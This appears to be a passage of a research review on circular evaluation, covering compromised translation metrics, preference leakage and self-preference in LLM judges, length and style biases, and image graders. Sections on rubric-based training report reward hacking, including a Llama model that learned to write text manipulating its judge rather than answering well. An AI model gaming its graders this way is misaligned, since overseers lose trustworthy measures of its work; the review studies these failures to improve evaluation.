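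### Correcting a compromised metric

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MintAdjust, which needs no human ratings. It uses a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. The forest is trained on translations from systems that did not use the compromised metric, to predict that metric's score for each translation from the scores of several other metrics. Its predictions for the suspect system's translations then replace the compromised metric's own scores.

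Suppose COMET gives a selected translation 88.4. Among unaffected translations with similar scores on chrF, CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX, the usual COMET score is 87.4. MintAdjust would report 87.4, on the assumption that the extra point came from the selection.

The test used WMT24, with Tower as the suspect system and COMET as the compromised metric. Success was measured by soft pairwise accuracy, which compares how much confidence human ratings and metric scores give for ranking one system above another. If the human ratings give a p-value of 0.02 for a pair of systems and the metric scores give 0.10, that pair scores 0.92. The table gives averages for pairs that include Tower. The last column covers only Tower's comparisons with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

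| Metric | All pairs | Strong systems only |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| XCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| COMET (compromised) | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MintAdjust | 0.828 | 0.685 |

The compromised metric did at least as well as the held-out ones, so switching to another single metric would not have helped here. MintAdjust's improvement over COMET is negligible across all pairs and only 0.007 for strong systems. The 0.007 comes from about 32 comparisons, and a different result in one of them could erase it.

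Other versions did better, with accuracy across all pairs reaching 0.866 when Pombal and colleagues used only reference-based metrics and fitted the forest on all the other systems. But they tried 18 combinations of metrics and fitting data on the same test, so the best figure is probably optimistic. Versions that used only chrF and BLEU did much worse, at 0.60 to 0.65. The correction therefore depends on neural metrics, which are the most likely to share COMET's errors.

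Because MintAdjust relies on other metrics, it can remove only the part of a metric's error that the others don't share. If all the metrics overrate translations with the same fault, the predicted score will also be too high. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that the inputs are biased and hope that a large set of metrics will dilute the bias.

Adding one metric that detects the fault may not be enough. The forest is trained on translations from unaffected systems, and if the fault is rare in them, it may give little weight to the metric that detects it. The method also requires knowing which metric a developer used, and developers of commercial systems often don't disclose this.

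## Language models trained and graded by related judges

Chatbot developers often use one language model to train another, then use the same model or a related one to grade the result. In a typical pipeline, the chatbot writes several answers to each prompt. A reward model (a preference scorer for text) or a strong general model picks a better and a worse answer, and the developer trains the chatbot on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO). Other developers use the scores directly in reinforcement learning, or train the chatbot to imitate the strong model's answers.

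Some benchmarks grade a chatbot by prompting a general-purpose language model to compare the chatbot's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. Two popular ones are AlpacaEval 2.0, with 805 questions, and Arena-Hard, with 500 harder questions. Both have used GPT-4 models as judges, and several chatbots on their leaderboards were trained on GPT models' outputs.

In *Autorubric* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash both trained a model and graded it, and the model's mean score on 81 prompts rose by 0.039. When GPT-5.4-mini was the grader, the gain was 0.023, about 60 percent as large. Both judges gave the tuned model 0.795, so the gains differed because GPT-5.4-mini gave the untuned model a higher score than Gemini did. Some of the difference may be sampling noise, since GPT-5.4-mini graded newly generated answers.

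### Preference leakage

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied judges related to the source of a model's training data. They distinguish three kinds of relation. The source and the judge can be the same model, one can inherit from the other (through fine-tuning or training on its outputs), or they can belong to the same family, as two versions of GPT do.

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They used each set of answers to train one copy of Mistral-7B and one of Qwen2.5-14B, which they call students. They chose versions of these models without chat training, since that training might already have included another model's outputs. Two copies of the same student, each trained on a different set of answers, then responded to the benchmark questions, and the two models that had produced their training answers judged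 the responses.

Let $W(i,j)$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$, and let $A_i$ be the average of the win rates that this student gets from the two judges. The preference leakage score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W(i,i)-A_i}{A_i}+\frac{W(j,j)-A_j}{A_j}\right].$$

On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student a win rate of 55.1 percent against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave GPT-4o's student 36.8 percent. GPT-4o's figure is 19.9 percent above the average of the two, 45.95. Gemini's student got 63.2 percent from Gemini and 44.9 percent from GPT-4o, so Gemini's figure is 16.9 percent above the average of those two. The leakage score is the mean of 19.9 and 16.9, which is 18.4 percent.

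When the students are about equally good and there are no ties, the score is close to the difference between the judges' win rates in percentage points, here 18.3. It doesn't show which judge is biased, and any bias they share cancels out.

The table gives the scores for Mistral students with GPT-4o and Gemini as the original teachers.

| Relation or training method | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Mean |
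|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, new prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Same model, preference labels only (DPO) | 7.7% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| Same model, examples in the prompt, no training | −4.2% | −1.1% | −2.7% |

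In the inheritance tests, a student trained on the judge's answers wrote the training data for a second student, and the bias passed through this extra step almost intact. The bias was much weaker when the judge and the model that trained the student were different members of the same family. When GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the bias score was 8.9 percent. With the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges, it fell to 2.8 percent. The older judges were also less capable, so they may just have been worse at telling the students apart.

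The DPO result is the most relevant to the pipeline described above. When the teacher only labelled pairs of answers, the score was 5.2 percent, less than a quarter of the figure for students that imitated its writing. However, the DPO student trained on a fixed set of labels, while reinforcement learning queries the judge throughout training and so gives the student far more opportunity to learn what the judge rewards.

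Every large score in the main experiment involved Gemini. The mean score for GPT-4o paired with Llama was −0.1 percent with Mistral students and 1.7 percent with Qwen students. Either neither judge favoured its student, or both may have had similar preferences. Li and colleagues later added Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and scores were 10 to 12 percent when it was paired with GPT-4o but close to zero or below when it was paired with Llama. Llama may favour its students less than the other judges do.

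The bias seems to depend largely on the style of the answers. Judges did no better than chance at recognising their students' work, but a small text classifier trained on the answers was right 82.4 percent of the time about which of the three students had written an answer. The leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5 to 9.0 percent when another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic features, and to 9.8 percent when formatting was removed.

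### Whether people agree with the related judge

To find out which judges were biased, Li and colleagues asked three annotators to compare students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions and took the majority choice. Gemini favoured its own students most relative to these choices, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama.

Li and colleagues also looked for leakage on public leaderboards. Three Vicuna models trained on GPT outputs ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a GPT-4 judge, than on LMArena, where people vote. GPT-4 Preview itself ranked one place higher. They treat this as evidence of a substantial real-world effect, but a shift of about one place for three models could easily be noise.

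A test on existing human labels is more informative. It compared how often the judge chose the GPT-4-related answer when people had preferred the other one with how often it made the opposite mistake. The first error rate was 17.8 percentage points higher. Instructing the judge to be impartial didn't help (18.3 points), but a correction estimated from similar held-out cases reduced the difference to 7.3 points. By one of the paper's two descriptions of these pairs, GPT-4 itself wrote one of the answers, so the 17.8 points may include a preference for its own text.

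### Judges that grade their own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text it wrote. In preference leakage, the judge favours text that a different model wrote and that the judge usually can't recognise, so excluding the judge's own answers from the test doesn't remove the bias.

A judge may also prefer its own answers because they are better. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out that a win rate alone can't separate bias from quality. If a judge picks its own answers 60 percent of the time and unbiased outside judges pick them 58 percent of the time, only the difference of two percentage points needs another explanation.

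*Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses three outside models to estimate quality, while *Play Favorites* (2025) uses human scores. After adjusting for quality, *Play Favorites* still finds positive self-bias in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but negative self-bias in Llama models when they judge faithfulness. Controlling for length hardly changed the self-bias estimates.

A judge that can't solve a problem will often fail to notice that its own solution is wrong. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore measures self-preference as how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer, minus how often it prefers a wrong answer to the same question from a similarly capable model.

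The 2026 evidence is mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Judges favoured answers from their own model family by about the same amount, and hiding who wrote each answer made little difference. However, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found an apparent preference that disappeared after adjusting for quality and removing two of its ten judges that barely distinguished good work from bad.

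*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) also found no self-preference when judges followed a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. Judges from both model families scored Sonnet 5's answers slightly higher than 5.6 Luna's, and the Luna judges did so by the larger margin. But the test compared only one model from each family, so some other difference between the models could have offset a bias.

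A rubric doesn't always remove the bias. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found it even when the criteria were objective. The bias was much worse when judges compared two answers side by side, the format AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use. A majority vote of judges from five model families reduced the bias.

These studies suggest that quality explains part of the raw preference, and that the rest varies widely between judges. An adjusted estimate for one judge is therefore a poor guide to another's.

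### Errors shared across developers

Using a judge from another developer avoids self-preference and most family bias, but models from different developers also make some of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a question with three wrong options, two models guessing among them at random would agree a third of the time. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, so replacing a weak grading judge with a strong one can make the grading errors more similar to those of a strong training judge.

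*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges give higher scores to models that behave like them. The correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84. Part of the correlation reflects quality, since accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges, but the relationship persisted after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), judges of two kinds and from several vendors agreed with one another more than with human labels. The study cannot establish how much of this agreement is shared error. The human raters may have followed conventions missing from the rubric, in which case the judges were applying the written criteria correctly but too literally.

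### Length and style

Favoring longer answers is the best-known error that reward models and judges share. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), the answers people choose in preference datasets tend to be longer, so a reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. If the judge does the same, training makes answers longer and raises their grades, even when the extra words add nothing.

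Formatting has a similar effect. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) examines reward models' preferences for extra paragraphs, bold text and exclamation marks. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges on pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one with markdown such as headings and bullet points. On 30 of these pairs, four of the judges chose markdown 73 to 97 percent of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57 percent of the time on average. The four judges came from Google, Anthropic and Meta, so switching developer would not have removed the bias. The human sample is small, but the gap for the most biased judges is about 40 percentage points.

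An answer's content can also mislead reward models and judges. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared how often people and these models preferred answers altered to be longer, vaguer or more full of jargon. Reward models differed most from people on vagueness and jargon, and judges differed most on length and vagueness, so vagueness is a weakness of both.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced the standard correction for length. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, it fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model, the question and the difference in length between the two answers. In simplified form, the chance that model $m$ wins on question $x$ is

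$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(a_m + b\,\Delta + c_x),$$

where $\Delta$ is the length difference. The benchmark then sets $\Delta$ to zero and averages over the questions. Suppose $a_m = 0.2$, $b = 0.8$, $c_x = 0$ and the model's answers are longer by $\Delta = 1$. The raw win rate is $\sigma(1.0)$, or 73 percent, and the length-controlled rate is $\sigma(0.2)$, or 55 percent.

The correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval's leaderboard and human votes from 0.93 to 0.98. As with image scorers, a good ranking of many different models is weak evidence that the judge can accurately score a single model tuned to exploit it.

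The corrected score still depends somewhat on length. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), changing only the target length given to a model moved its length-controlled win rate between 23 and 29 percent. The regression also doesn't correct for formatting, tone or jargon, and *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that correcting one bias can lead training to exploit the others more. A judge can also still favor its students' style after the correction. Li and colleagues measured leakage scores of 18 to 20 percent for pairs involving Gemini on AlpacaEval 2.0, which they chose partly because it reduces the effect of length.

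### Gains that survived regrading

Some gains from a closely related judge hold up well. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write short fiction, using a frozen copy of the original model as the judge. For each prompt, the judge compared the model's stories in pairs, one criterion at a time. The researchers added a new criterion to the reward every 100 steps. In preliminary runs with a single criterion, overall quality had peaked around step 100 and then declined, while performance on the criterion kept improving.

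The table shows win rates against the untuned model. The first row is a standard method with a fixed rubric and absolute scores.

| Tuning method | GPT-5.2 | Claude 4.5 Opus | DeepSeek V3.2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric | 61.1% | 51.7% | 53.9% | Not tested |
| Changing rubric, pairwise | 69.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% | 70.5% |

The three human annotators, all professionals, each compared 500 pairs, and their result was at least as favourable as any outside judge's. The gain was therefore not an artefact of using related judges for training and grading. However, a 4-billion-parameter model has a lot of room to improve, and the changing reward gave it less time to exploit any one criterion.

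In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) also used a frozen copy of the original model as the judge when they trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write research plans. Machine learning experts preferred the tuned model's plans in 70 percent of comparisons, but found them clearer to carry out in only 43.7 percent and more feasible in only 36.4 percent.

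The training judge missed this fault. During training, it rated the plans as increasingly efficient in cost and effort, while Claude Sonnet 4 rated them as less and less efficient. The two judges' overall scores also began to diverge after about step 120, and Goel and colleagues used the model from step 100. The 70 percent therefore comes from training that they stopped early with help from an outside judge.

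People may also see less difference between outputs than judges do. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), the majority vote of four judges gave a tuned model 63.3 percent wins and 13.3 percent losses against the original. The human majority gave it 50.7 percent wins and 8.7 percent losses, and the rest were ties. The human win rate was lower because people called more ties. With ties excluded, people preferred the tuned model 85 percent of the time and the judges 83 percent. The human annotators were non-experts and the test was small.

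Two other studies varied either the training judge or the grading judge, but not both. *QUBRIC* (2026) trained models with three different judges, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the resulting models similarly and well above their starting point. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash with GPT-4.1 as the grader, and its method still outperformed the alternatives on all four benchmarks.

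Regrading with a different judge can even increase the measured gain. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) improved a research agent's prompt, and the measured gain on 12 tasks was 0.069 with a related judge and 0.129 with Claude Opus 4.8. The related judge was more lenient. A lenient judge can also overrate the original system, which leaves less room for a higher score after the improvement.

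### Gains that faded or reversed

Longer training on a weak judge can lower a model's score from a stronger judge, even as the weak judge's score rises. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and graded it every 20 steps with both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The score from Claude peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and averaged 28.2 percent between steps 400 and 600, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising, to 72 percent. On science questions, the score from Claude fell from 67.5 to about 46 percent.

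Yang and colleagues note that a constant difference in strictness can't explain curves that move in opposite directions. Randomly leaving out about half of the criteria at each training step reduced the decline on science questions, and the final score was about 53 percent, but the peak was hardly any higher. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* reports a similar divergence. Over 140 steps, one model's rating from its training judge rose from 1808 to 1971, while its rating from the reference judge fell from 803 to 502.

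In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared weak and strong training judges. Every 25 steps, they measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by the training judge that a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share on medical prompts rose from 39 to 65 percent during training. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

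These shares are minimums, because a mistake by the training judge went uncounted if even one panel member made it too. GPT-5.4 comes from the same developer as both training judges, so this may have happened fairly often. On the separate medical benchmark HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge had lost a quarter of its peak gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving. Yang and colleagues' study also comes from Scale AI and uses the same weak judge and source of rubrics, so the two studies are not fully independent evidence.

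Training with a stronger judge did not make up for a faulty rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the original model with the one trained using the strong judge. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of medical prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when they did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

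The rubrics put about 90 percent of their weight on things an answer should contain and little on errors or padding it should avoid. The tuned model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. The judges without a rubric marked these long answers down, so not all current judges prefer longer answers. No people compared the answers, so doctors might still agree with the rubric's scores.

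Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, report the most extreme failure. They used GPT-OSS-120B as a gold judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its verdicts, then trained models against the small judges. When the small judges scored without reasoning first, the models followed the familiar pattern: their training score rose, but their gold score eventually fell. When the small judges had also learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, both scores kept rising.

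The gold score rose because an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had learned to write text that manipulated the judge instead of answering the question well. This text still fooled GPT-OSS-120B after Liu and colleagues rewrote the judging instructions to target the trick. The Llama model then scored 89.6 percent on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard's second version, where GPT-4.1 was the judge. Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2 percent, and OpenAI's o3 scored 92.4 percent.

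A second model, trained on pairwise comparisons, scored 90.8 percent on creative writing and 86.2 percent on hard prompts, even with the benchmark's correction for style. GPT-4.1 was not used in training either model, but it comes from the same developer as the gold judge. Liu and colleagues did not report Arena-Hard scores from a judge in another model family. They found the first model's strategy by reading its answers, and it appeared consistently in more than 100 of them.

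## Ensembles, object detectors and vision-language judges as graders

Image researchers who distrust a single preference scorer usually average several scorers, check images with an object detector and fixed rules, or question a vision-language judge, which is a general model that reads images and text. Developers have also trained generators on each of these graders, so using them for evaluation can be circular too.

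### Averaging several scorers

Suppose $k$ scorers have errors of equal variance, and any two of the errors have correlation $r$. The sum of the errors has $k$ variance terms and $k(k-1)$ covariance terms, each equal to $r\,\mathrm{var}(e)$. Dividing by $k^2$ gives the variance of the average error:

$$\mathrm{var}(\bar e) = \frac{\mathrm{var}(e)\,\big(1+(k-1)r\big)}{k}.$$

With $\mathrm{var}(e) = 1$, this works out as follows.

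| Number of scorers | $r = 0$ | $r = 0.3$ | $r = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.60 |

Averaging several scorers cancels their independent errors but not the errors they share, so the variance of the average error never falls below $r\,\mathrm{var}(e)$, where $\mathrm{var}(e)$ is the error variance of a single scorer and $r$ is the correlation between the errors of any two. At $r = 0.6$, averaging nine scorers reduces the variance about as much as averaging one and a half independent ones would.

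In the earlier best-of-16 example, selecting with one scorer raised true quality by 1.25, and a perfect scorer would have raised it by 1.77. Selecting with the average of nine scorers raises it by 1.68 if their errors are independent, but only by 1.38 if each pair of errors has correlation $r = 0.6$.

Averaging helps even less with grading. Suppose a developer selects with one scorer and grades with the average of many others, whose errors each have a correlation of 0.6 with the training scorer's error. The average's error still has a covariance of 0.6 with the training scorer's error, however many scorers are averaged. The measured gain is therefore 2.00 whether the developer grades with one held-out scorer or a hundred.

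Scorers with negatively correlated errors are the exception. If two scorers each have an error variance of 1 and their errors correlate at $r = -0.5$, their averaged score has an error variance of 0.25, half of what two independent scorers would give.

### A nine-scorer ensemble for inpainting

HPSv2 and PickScore seem to be such a pair, at least for colour and lighting. In *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), the extended version of their inpainting study, Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 rate these qualities in images from the tuned models. The BrushNet model trained on HPSv2 scored 79.2 for brightness and 81.3 for colour, while the one trained on PickScore scored 73.5 and 70.6. A BrushNet model trained on an ensemble of nine scorers fell in between, at 78.2 and 78.5.

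Shen and colleagues built the ensemble by choosing the best and worst candidates for each preference pair by their average rank across the nine scorers. With identical training settings, the ensemble ranked second on GPT-4 marks in three of the four combinations of generator and test set, and sixth in the other. But the best single scorer differed between the two generators, so with the ensemble the developer didn't have to guess which one would suit. Kovacs and colleagues' translation ensemble did better, beating single metrics in human ratings.

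The plain ensemble still led to some reward hacking. After tuning the settings, Shen and colleagues compared it with CaPO, an existing method that puts the scorers on a common scale before averaging them. On FLUX.1 Fill, the plain ensemble got higher scores from eight of the nine scorers but a lower mark from GPT-4 (87.6 against 88.5). Both marks were well above the untuned model's 83.9, so the images had not got worse, but some of the plain ensemble's extra score did not reflect better quality.

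Shen and colleagues then calibrated the ensemble with their own method, which values each image by the share of rival candidates it outranks, averaged over the scorers. If the preferred image outranks 80 percent of its rivals and the rejected one 25 percent, the gap is 0.55. Training moves the generator's preference for the better image towards 0.55 and no further, whereas ordinary DPO keeps increasing it. The GPT-4 score rose to 88.5 on FLUX.1 Fill, level with CaPO, and from 83.1 to 83.7 on BrushNet.

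These gains are uncertain. The BrushNet improvement is smaller than the plain ensemble's reported standard deviation of 0.9. On FLUX.1 Fill, another variant weighted each scorer by the GPT-4 mark of the model trained with it. If the weights were the raw marks, they differed by only one or two percent, which would seldom change the winning image. Yet GPT-4's mark for that variant was 89.2, which is 1.6 points above the plain ensemble's. Retraining noise may therefore be as large as the 0.9-point gain credited to calibration.

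Calibration also failed to remove the scorers' shared errors, as expected from the algebra. Shen and colleagues found that their calibrated ensemble amplified these biases. They compensated by giving more weight to CLIPScore and Perception Encoder, two scorers they had earlier judged unreliable as graders. To make that correction, they had to know which biases to counter, and they could not have learned this from any average of the scores.

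### Object detectors and fixed rules

Object detectors aren't trained on preference data, so they should not share a preference scorer's biases. *GenEval* (2023) introduced the best-known test that uses a detector as the grader. Its prompts are short and checkable, such as "a photo of three apples". The detector, Mask2Former, finds the objects in the image, and fixed rules check whether the right ones are present, in the right number and position. The test uses CLIP to classify the colour of detected objects, so this part is not fully independent of scorers built on CLIP.

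GenEval originally matched human judgement fairly well, agreeing with annotators on 83 percent of images, while annotators agreed with one another on 88 percent. CLIPScore, which uses the same type of backbone as PickScore, reached 80 percent. GenEval led CLIPScore by 22 points on counting, but CLIPScore was slightly ahead on single objects and colours. A detector's advantage is therefore mostly on the harder kinds of prompt.

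Researchers also began using GenEval as a training reward, since a pass-or-fail result is enough for reinforcement learning. The generators that Passaro and colleagues examined had trained on GenEval's checks, so their GenEval scores are circular even though no preference data are involved.

A generator can pass more often just by drawing objects in a way the detector recognises. Suppose 85 percent of a generator's images match their prompts, and the detector passes 80 percent of these and none of the others. The generator's score is 68 percent. If training only makes the objects plainer and easier to detect, the score can rise to 85 percent even though no more images match their prompts.

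### How GenEval drifted from human judgement

GenEval still uses the same object detector as in 2023, although generators have changed since then. A comparison with more than 23,000 human annotations of outputs from eight popular generators found that GenEval's scores for recent models differed from human judgement by as much as 17.7 percentage points. The improvements claimed for new generators on this test are typically two or three points.

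Many of the errors are recognition failures. In *EPIC*, Mun, Cho and Ok (2026) asked GPT-5.5 to re-examine 227 images made with their own method that GenEval had failed. GPT-5.5 accepted 190 (84 percent).

| Type of prompt | Failed by GenEval | Accepted by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Colours of two objects | 90 | 75 |
| Colour of one object | 41 | 29 |
| Counting | 41 | 35 |
| Position | 36 | 32 |
| Two objects | 16 | 16 |
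| Single object | 3 | 3 |

The method scored 90.0 on GenEval. If the 227 failures are about a tenth of the images, accepting GPT-5.5's verdicts would raise the score to roughly 98, leaving almost no room for a better generator to score higher. But GPT-5.5 reviewed only the failures, so the audit doesn't measure how many bad images GenEval passed. GPT-5.5 can also be wrong, and no human checked its verdicts.

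In *DynEval*, Marjit, Baiju and colleagues (2026) point to images in artistic styles that were rare or missing in the training data as a problem for object detectors. This suggests that using a detector as a reward might penalise a generator for an image's style, such as when it draws an apple in watercolour.

A newer detector reduces the problem but does not remove its source. *NegT2IBench* (2026), a test of prompts that specify what an image should leave out, uses a recent detector and separate models for attributes and depth, with no generative language model involved in its verdicts. Mun and colleagues also built their method on modern detection tools, then had GPT-5.6 Sol audit 1,000 of the tools' decisions. The tools still err mainly by rejecting correct images. When they marked a requirement as satisfied, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed 92 percent of the time, but they recognised only 62 percent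 of the requirements that it judged satisfied, and only 37 percent for actions and roles.

### How vision-language judges score

A vision-language judge can compare two images, score one image, or answer a checklist of yes-or-no questions. The simplest checklist score is the share of "yes" answers, which the Arena study used as a reward. *WeGenBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines such a checklist with a second method, in which the judge reasons about the image and deducts points for faults.

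GenEval 2, the successor to GenEval, uses the probability that a judge assigns to each correct answer. The method of averaging these probabilities greatly affects the score. If an image has a probability of 0.95 for each of four requirements and 0.10 for a fifth, the ordinary average is 0.78. The geometric mean, the fifth root of their product, is 0.61 because it is more sensitive to a single low value.

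Mun and colleagues report both for FLUX.2-Klein-9B, an open generator. Their method checks each image against a list of requirements, then edits it or generates another until an image meets them. The method raised the ordinary average by 11 points (from 79.1 to 90.3) and the geometric mean for the same images by 37 points (from 34.2 to 71.5).

### How well the judges match people

Vision-language judges can predict human choices better than preference scorers, depending on the model and how it is prompted. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested both on MMRB2, a set of human comparisons from different sources than the scorers' training data. Among the scorers, HPSv3 picked the preferred image 59.4 percent of the time, PickScore 57.4 percent and ImageReward 53.0 percent. The table gives the judges' accuracy in percent, counting a tie as half right.

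| Judge | Compares two images | Marks each image alone | Marks each alone, using learned rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.4 | 58.0 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1 | 56.9 | 67.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.8 | 62.1 | 71.4 |

The small Qwen judge outperformed HPSv3 only when given the rules. Gemini 3 Flash generated candidate rules that might explain people's choices in 256 labelled pairs. A regression then selected the rules that best predicted those choices and weighted them. The judge scores an image by its probability of answering "yes" to each rule.

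On familiar ground, a trained scorer can still win. HPSv3 reached 74.0 percent on its own test pairs, against 65.6 percent for Gemini 3 Flash comparing the images directly. (For PickScore and HPSv2, Kao and colleagues' results on the scorers' own test sets match Ma and colleagues' earlier figures with the two names exchanged, so one of the tables probably has them the wrong way round.)

The judges agree with people more often on narrower questions. *MDMR-Bench* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collected 5,924 human answers to checklist questions about images made from several reference pictures. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Doubao 1.8 each agreed with the human majority about 85 percent of the time, and Qwen3-VL-32B agreed 80 percent of the time. The paper also found that judges agree with one another more on checklists than on overall marks, which makes the results more repeatable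 but not necessarily more accurate.

Vision-language judges are known to be weak at grading text inside images. Liang and colleagues warn that these judges often accept misspelled words, apparently because they read a misspelling as the expected word. The researchers therefore add a program that reads the letters.

### When the same family writes the questions and grades the answers

Training and grading can also share an error through their checklists. Suppose a prompt asks for a watercolour of three cups to the left of a blue bowl, and a model writes a list of questions that covers the cups, the bowl and their positions but omits the watercolour style. If that checklist supplies the training reward, the generator can ignore the style without lowering its reward. If the same model writes the grading checklist and omits the style again, the grade will miss the error, even if a different model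 answers the questions.

Such omissions are common on ordinary prompts. Mun and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-32B to turn prompts into lists of requirements. GPT-5.6 Sol judged the lists complete for 98 percent of GenEval 2's prompts but only 74 percent of DrawBench's, where they often omitted pose, style, roles and overall composition. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the lists itself, it judged them complete for 82 percent of DrawBench's prompts. Mun and colleagues note that this improvement may be partly circular, because the same model wrote and checked the lists.

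Zheng and colleagues had people audit 2,962 of their Gemini-written questions and found only 37 that were wrong, ambiguous or unanswerable. This suggests that the questions are mostly sound, but the audit did not cover questions that Gemini left out.

In Mun and colleagues' repeated runs on GenEval 2, Qwen3-VL-32B both helped steer the method and graded the result. Their method scored 65.9 and the plain generator scored 35.7. They also ran a blind human test on DrawBench, in which 25 volunteers compared their method's images with each rival's. The table shows the human results alongside the automatic scores from the main runs. BoN+NVILA uses a vision-language model to pick the best of 32 images, while T2I-Copilot and RAISE refine images using a language model's feedback.

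| Method | GenEval | GenEval 2 | ImageReward (DrawBench) | Share of people who thought *EPIC* matched the prompt better (DrawBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain generator | 85.0 | 34.2 | 1.21 | 54.1% |
| BoN+NVILA | 96.4 | 41.6 | 1.27 | 49.0% |
| T2I-Copilot | 86.0 | 36.6 | 1.20 | 47.7% |
| RAISE | 96.3 | 52.2 | 1.19 | 46.7% |
| *EPIC* | 90.0 | 71.5 | 1.04 | |

The automatic graders rank the methods very differently. *EPIC* comes first by a wide margin on GenEval 2, third on GenEval and last on ImageReward. Human ratings showed no significant difference between *EPIC* and any rival in prompt matching or visual quality. A method that doubled the plain generator's GenEval 2 score won only 54 percent of human comparisons against it.

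This doesn't refute the GenEval 2 gain, because the prompts are different. GenEval 2 has prompts like "two stone motorcycles behind six green rabbits behind a black violin", which suit a method that works through a list of requirements. The gain may be real on such prompts and still matter little on others. Qwen's double role also doesn't seem to explain the whole gain. When Mun and colleagues replaced the separate vision tools with Qwen as the checker, the GenEval 2 score fell to 63.7. If the method had succeeded mainly by fitting Qwen's judgments, the score should have risen, although the Qwen version also made fewer attempts per prompt.

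Kao and colleagues' training experiment is harder to classify. They tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge and Gemini's rules as the criteria. This raised the model's score on the short prompts of the UniGenBench++ benchmark from 61.0 to 62.7, while training on HPSv3 lowered it to 58.8. Marjit and colleagues describe the benchmark's judge as Gemini 2.5 Flash, whereas Mun and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-32B as its official judge. Either one would be related to part of Kao and colleagues' reward, which combined Gemini's rules with a Qwen3-VL judge.

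Their human test is better evidence. Thirty annotators chose among images from four models: the original, one trained on a preference scorer, one trained with rules from an older method, and the new one. They picked the new model's image 44.8 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. The test used only 20 prompts, so the published margin of error of about four points is probably too narrow for prompts in general.

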